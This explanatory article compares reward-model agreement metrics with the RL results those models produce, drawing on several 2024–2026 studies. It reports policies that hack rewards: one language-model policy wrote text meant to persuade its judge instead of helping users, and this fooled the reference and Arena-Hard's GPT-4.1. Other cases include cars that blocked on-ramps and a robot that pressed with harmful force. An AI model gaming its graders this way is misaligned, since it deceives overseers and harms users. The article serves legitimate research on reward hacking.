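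*Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* reports a more favourable result for reward models that score an image by how well it matches a written goal. Fine-tuning taught the models simple facts about each task, such as that a pole leaning left deserves the same score as one leaning equally far right. Policies then learned faster and often reached a higher true reward, and the EPIC distance fell on all four tasks. For three of the tasks, half of the observations came from a random policy and half from an expert.

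The last column of the table shows how many simulated preference comparisons the researchers needed to make an ordinary preference-trained model perform as well.

| Task | Distance before | Distance after | Comparisons needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 0.43 | 0.28 | 5,608 |
| MountainCar (driving up a hill) | 0.31 | 0.23 | 670 |
| Reach (moving a robot arm) | 0.34 | 0.31 | 13,516 |
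| ReposeCube (turning a cube in a robot hand) | 0.30 | 0.26 | 8,755 |

The distance and the results improved together, but the size of the drop in distance is a poor guide to how much the results improved. Reach had the smallest drop in distance and the largest saving in comparisons, although the tasks differ too much for this to be a strict test. For these results, the researchers had first trained the original models on the true reward until they could partly solve each task. Fine-tuning also lowered the distance for weaker starting models. On most tasks, some of these models that had failed before could then train a successful policy, but fine-tuning could not achieve this for a model that had barely learned the task.

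The two studies are compatible. The fine-tuning study compares two versions of one reward model, which probably have similar shaping, so a lower distance mostly reflects fewer errors. Reward functions that a language model writes from scratch can differ greatly in shaping, and EPIC removes that difference even though shaping affects learning.

### Scores that are too close together

The proof by Razin and colleagues that a perfectly accurate reward model can still train a policy slowly is easiest to follow for a simple policy that has one adjustable number, or logit, for each response. A higher logit makes the response more likely. Policy-gradient training changes each logit at a rate of:

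probability of the response × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

Suppose the policy gives either a poor response or a good one, each about half the time. Grader A scores them 0.50 and 0.51, and grader B scores them 0 and 1. The push towards the good response is its probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. That is 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0025 under A and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under B, which is 100 times as strong. Rescaling A's scores to run from 0 to 1 may not help, because they already do if A gives 1 to a brilliant response and 0 to gibberish, even when the policy almost never writes either.

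A Pearson distance does not reveal the problem, because on the two responses that the policy usually gives, both graders have a correlation of 1 with any reference that prefers the good response. Methods such as GRPO, which divide by the standard deviation of each group, should be less affected because they amplify small gaps, but they also amplify any noise in the scores.

Razin and colleagues also proved that a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can train a policy quickly, as long as it scores one very good response far above the rest. The best reward model depends on the policy, because a model that gives widely different scores to one policy's usual responses may give similar scores to another's.

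They tested this by training a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on six reward models, with a stronger reward model as the reference. Five were trained on different mixtures of the language model's own responses and other models' responses. The sixth was the reference itself, with smaller gaps between scores but the same order. They normalised all the scores to the same scale.

| Measured before training | Correlation with the rise in reference reward after one pass through the data |
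|---|---|
| Variance of scores on the policy's responses | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's responses | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other models' responses | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

The study used only six reward models, and the negative correlations depend heavily on the sixth, which the researchers built to be accurate and slow. Among the other five, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses were positively correlated, so we can't tell from those five which of the two mattered.

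Judging a reward model by variance alone can also mislead. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest benchmark score had the most widely spread scores. Policies trained on it raised its own scores the most, but not the reference's. Variance affects how fast training changes the policy, while accuracy affects whether those changes are improvements. Best-of-N selection involves no training, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it.

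### Errors that do no harm or even help

Under the same formula, a wrong score can speed up training. In the table, a policy has a small chance of giving the best response and a much larger chance of giving a mediocre one. The grader matches the reference except that it gives the mediocre response the lowest possible score.

| Response | Probability | Reference | Push under the reference | Grader | Push under the grader |
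|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | 1 | 0.014 | 1 | 0.020 |
| Mediocre | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.372 | −1 | −0.006 |
| Bad | 0.69 | −1 | −0.386 | −1 | −0.014 |

Training with the reference pushes the policy towards the mediocre response 26 times as strongly as towards the best one. The policy soon gives the mediocre response nearly every time. Its average reward is then close to 0.8, so it gains little by changing, and the best response has become even rarer. Training with the grader makes only the best response more likely. Shang and colleagues proved that the delay in learning the best response with the reference can be arbitrarily long if that response is rare enough at the start.

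Weighted by the policy's probabilities, this grader has a correlation of only 0.17 with the reference and a distance of 0.64. An evaluator who went by the distance would reject it. But the error helps only because the policy can find the best response. If it never does, the error has steered the policy away from a response worth 0.8. An evaluator usually can't know in advance whether the policy will find the best response, so this case is a better argument for running a trial than for tolerating errors.

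Shang and colleagues also found the effect in a small language model that had to satisfy two constraints in each response, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a point only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one under partial credit, but learned both under the all-or-nothing reward. With some other pairs of constraints, the all-or-nothing reward failed and partial credit worked.

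Other errors are usually harmless, such as a wrong score for a bad response that still falls below the policy's average.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A language-model grader can reach the correct verdict for a reason that will not hold for other responses. For example, given two replies to someone upset about a failed presentation, it might choose the kinder one because that reply has bullet points. A policy trained on this grader may learn to write bullet points.

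In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two graders, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. They used each grader to train the same policy. Both graders' scores rose throughout training, but the policy's average result on other tests improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

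The researchers therefore proposed a *fidelity score*, which counts a verdict only if it is correct and the grader's reasons match a reference explanation. They calculated how well accuracy and fidelity predicted the trained policies' average results. The last two columns of the table show the same calculation on their published scores, excluding RRM-32B.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, 7 graders | Fidelity, 7 graders | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
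|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Human preferences from Chatbot Arena | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Most of the difference between 0.37 and 0.95 comes from one grader. That grader matters because a collapse is what teams most want to foresee, and accuracy did not predict this one. For the other six graders, accuracy predicted results fairly well, and fidelity did only somewhat better.

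There are other reasons for caution. Lai and colleagues trained two of the seven graders specifically to give reasons that matched the reference explanations, and these two produced the best policies. Gemini 3 Pro supplied those explanations and also judged whether the graders' reasons matched them. Fidelity also didn't always predict how well the policy performed. Training the 14B grader on verdicts alone lowered its fidelity on HelpSteer3 from 44.5% to 40.1%, yet the policy trained with it averaged 59.4, slightly above the 59.1 with the original grader.

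### When the reference is fooled too

All these tests depend on the reference being able to recognise a good result. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show how it can fail to do so. They used a large language model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some judges gave a score immediately and others reasoned first. The researchers then trained policies on each judge for up to 1,200 steps and used the reference to score the policies' outputs.

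| Judge | Agreement with the reference (Krippendorff's alpha) | Reference's scores for the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the reference | 0.90 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on scores only | 0.86 | Failed to reach a high level |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the reference's reasoning | 0.86 | Became very high |
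| 8B, reasoning, trained on the reference's reasoning | 0.89 | Became very high |

Agreement was nearly useless for predicting the outcome here. The 4B judge had one of the lowest agreement figures, but the reference grader scored policies trained on it far higher than those trained on the 14B judges.

One policy trained with a judge that copied the reference's reasoning learned to deceive the reference. The scores alone would suggest that copying the reasoning prevents this, but when the researchers read the policy's responses, they found them useless to the user and made up largely of text meant to persuade a judge that they were good. Changing the reference's instructions to warn against this did not stop it. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the popular benchmark Arena-Hard, where the 8-billion-parameter policy scored about 90% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5.

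Judges that match the reference more closely may also share its weaknesses, and a policy that learns to exploit those weaknesses would then get inflated scores from both. Liu and colleagues saw the reference's scores rise slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply, so a short trial would have missed the problem.

A hand-written reference can fail in the same way. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two authors rated 257 video clips of trained policies for *completion* (whether the robot did the task) and *naturalness* (whether it did so in the way they expected). Completion ratings had a rank correlation with benchmark scores of 0.78 on Meta-World, but only 0.36 on Assistax, where a robot cares for a patient, and 0.26 on HumanoidBench, where a humanoid robot walks and crawls.

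The gap arises partly because people can't see contact force or exact speed in a video, and partly because the reference reward was flawed. On HumanoidBench, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. Two simple hand-written controllers, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked on the spot, earned about as much. On Assistax, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

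Human ratings are an imperfect replacement. The two raters' scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 on completion and 0.54 on naturalness, based on only 24 clips and 17 clips respectively. They gave the same completion score just 42% of the time. The correlation can still be high because it ignores whether one rater is stricter. Ratings this rough can't separate two decent policies, but they are good enough to identify a robot that hops backwards when it should walk. On HumanoidBench, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible.

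### How far optimisation can go

A correlation measured before training describes the outputs of the original policy, so it protects less against reward hacking as the policy changes. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) calculate how much this protection weakens. They say that reward hacking has occurred when a policy optimised for the grader earns less true reward than the original policy, which they call the *base policy*.

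Let r be the correlation between the grader and the true reward on the base policy's outputs. If we measure each gain in standard deviations of the corresponding score under the base policy, then:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [grader's gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average ratio of new to old probability over the new policy's outputs, minus 1, so it is 0 if the policy hasn't changed.

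The bound follows in three steps:

1. Standardise both scores on the base policy's outputs. The grader's score is then r times the true score plus an error that is uncorrelated with the true score and has variance 1 − r².
2. The grader's gain is therefore r times the true gain plus the change in the average error.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving the policy by χ² can raise the average error by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Subtracting this and dividing by r gives the bound.

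For complete text responses, the centred correlation can replace r, because both policies answer the same prompts and a per-prompt shift doesn't affect either gain.

Best-of-N selection is a convenient example because χ² has a known value, (N − 1)²/(2N − 1), when there are no ties. The table assumes that the grader's scores are normally distributed.

| N | Grader's gain | Correlation needed to guarantee any true gain | Guaranteed true gain if r = 0.98 | Guaranteed true gain if r = 0.90 |
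|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.76 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 64 | 2.3 | 0.91 | 1.3 | None |
| 256 | 2.8 | 0.97 | 0.6 | None |

For N = 16 and a correlation of 0.98, the bound guarantees a gain of 1.3 standard deviations, compared with only about 0.2 from the cruder limit based on the coverage ratio K. But beyond a certain N, the guaranteed gain shrinks even though the grader's own score keeps rising. The bound describes the worst case, and a grader whose errors are spread evenly will do better.

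Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further. Suppose 1% of the new policy's outputs are of a kind that has become a million times as likely as before. Then χ² is at least about 10,000, and with a correlation of 0.98 the bound subtracts 20 standard deviations from the grader's gain. No realistic gain is that large, so the correlation no longer guarantees anything.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore suggest training on the grader's score minus a penalty of √χ², weighted by √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the grader's scores, where r is the correlation. The weight is 0.44 standard deviations for a correlation of 0.90 and 0.20 for 0.98, so a better grader allows more optimisation. They tried this in five environments. In one, a few self-driving cars influence traffic, and the grader rewards average speed, which is associated with short journeys when people drive normally. Without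 a penalty, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the highway but left cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

| True reward | Base policy | Trained without a penalty | Trained with the χ² penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
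| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In all five cases, the grader correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training without a penalty led to a much lower true reward than not training at all. The penalty prevented this, but the table shows the best of several penalty strengths, and the researchers needed the true reward to pick it. For the chatbot, the usual KL penalty did almost as well, reaching 16.81.

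In tasks with many steps, the penalty has to compare the situations the policies reach as well as the actions they choose. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time takes actions similar to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. On this insulin task, penalising differences in actions alone did not improve on the base policy.

### Comparing several graders in a trial

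A team can check whether agreement predicts results for its own purpose by using several graders under the same conditions. Shang and colleagues' experiment with 13 reward models is a good example. They repeated every run three times and calculated how much improvement a team would lose by picking the most accurate reward model.

Correlations based on only a few graders are very uncertain. With 13 graders, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.8. With seven, as in the study by Lai and colleagues, the interval for a correlation of 0.37 runs from about −0.5 to 0.9. A team with only four or five graders should use the trial to choose among them, not as evidence about agreement in general. The graders should vary in quality, and including one that the team has deliberately made worse helps check that the trial can detect a bad grader.

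The team should record each grader's distance from the reference, and the variance of its scores on the policy's responses, before seeing any results. The trial then depends on the use:

- **For best-of-N selection**, all graders choose from the same N responses to each of several hundred new prompts. The reference scores the chosen responses, plus one random response per prompt as a baseline. Graders often choose the same response, so this takes fewer reference scores than it might seem.
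- **For training**, each run starts from the same policy and uses the same prompts and number of steps, with at least three runs per grader. The team first rescales the graders to the same standard deviation and gives each the same number of attempts at setting the penalty. A grader with widely spread scores can still move the policy faster, so the team should also compare policies that have drifted equally far from the start.

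In a training trial, the reference should score fresh outputs from several checkpoints, including one trained for as long as the longest run the team plans. The scorers shouldn't know which grader was used to train the model that produced an output. If the reference is a language model, people should also read a sample of the outputs it scored highest, particularly if its labels were used to train the graders.

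The most useful summary is what the team would have lost by trusting the distance. Suppose five graders give these results, where the gain is the improvement over the starting policy by the reference's count:

| Grader | Distance from the reference | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 6 |
| B | 0.24 | 9 |
| C | 0.31 | 8 |
| D | 0.38 | 3 |
| E | 0.45 | −2 |

The rank correlation between closeness and gain is 0.7, but choosing the closest grader, A, gives a gain of 6 when 9 was possible, so the team misses a third of the available improvement. Choosing at random would have given 4.8 on average. If repeated runs vary by about one point, closeness is enough to rule out D and E, but the team needs the trial to choose between A, B and C.
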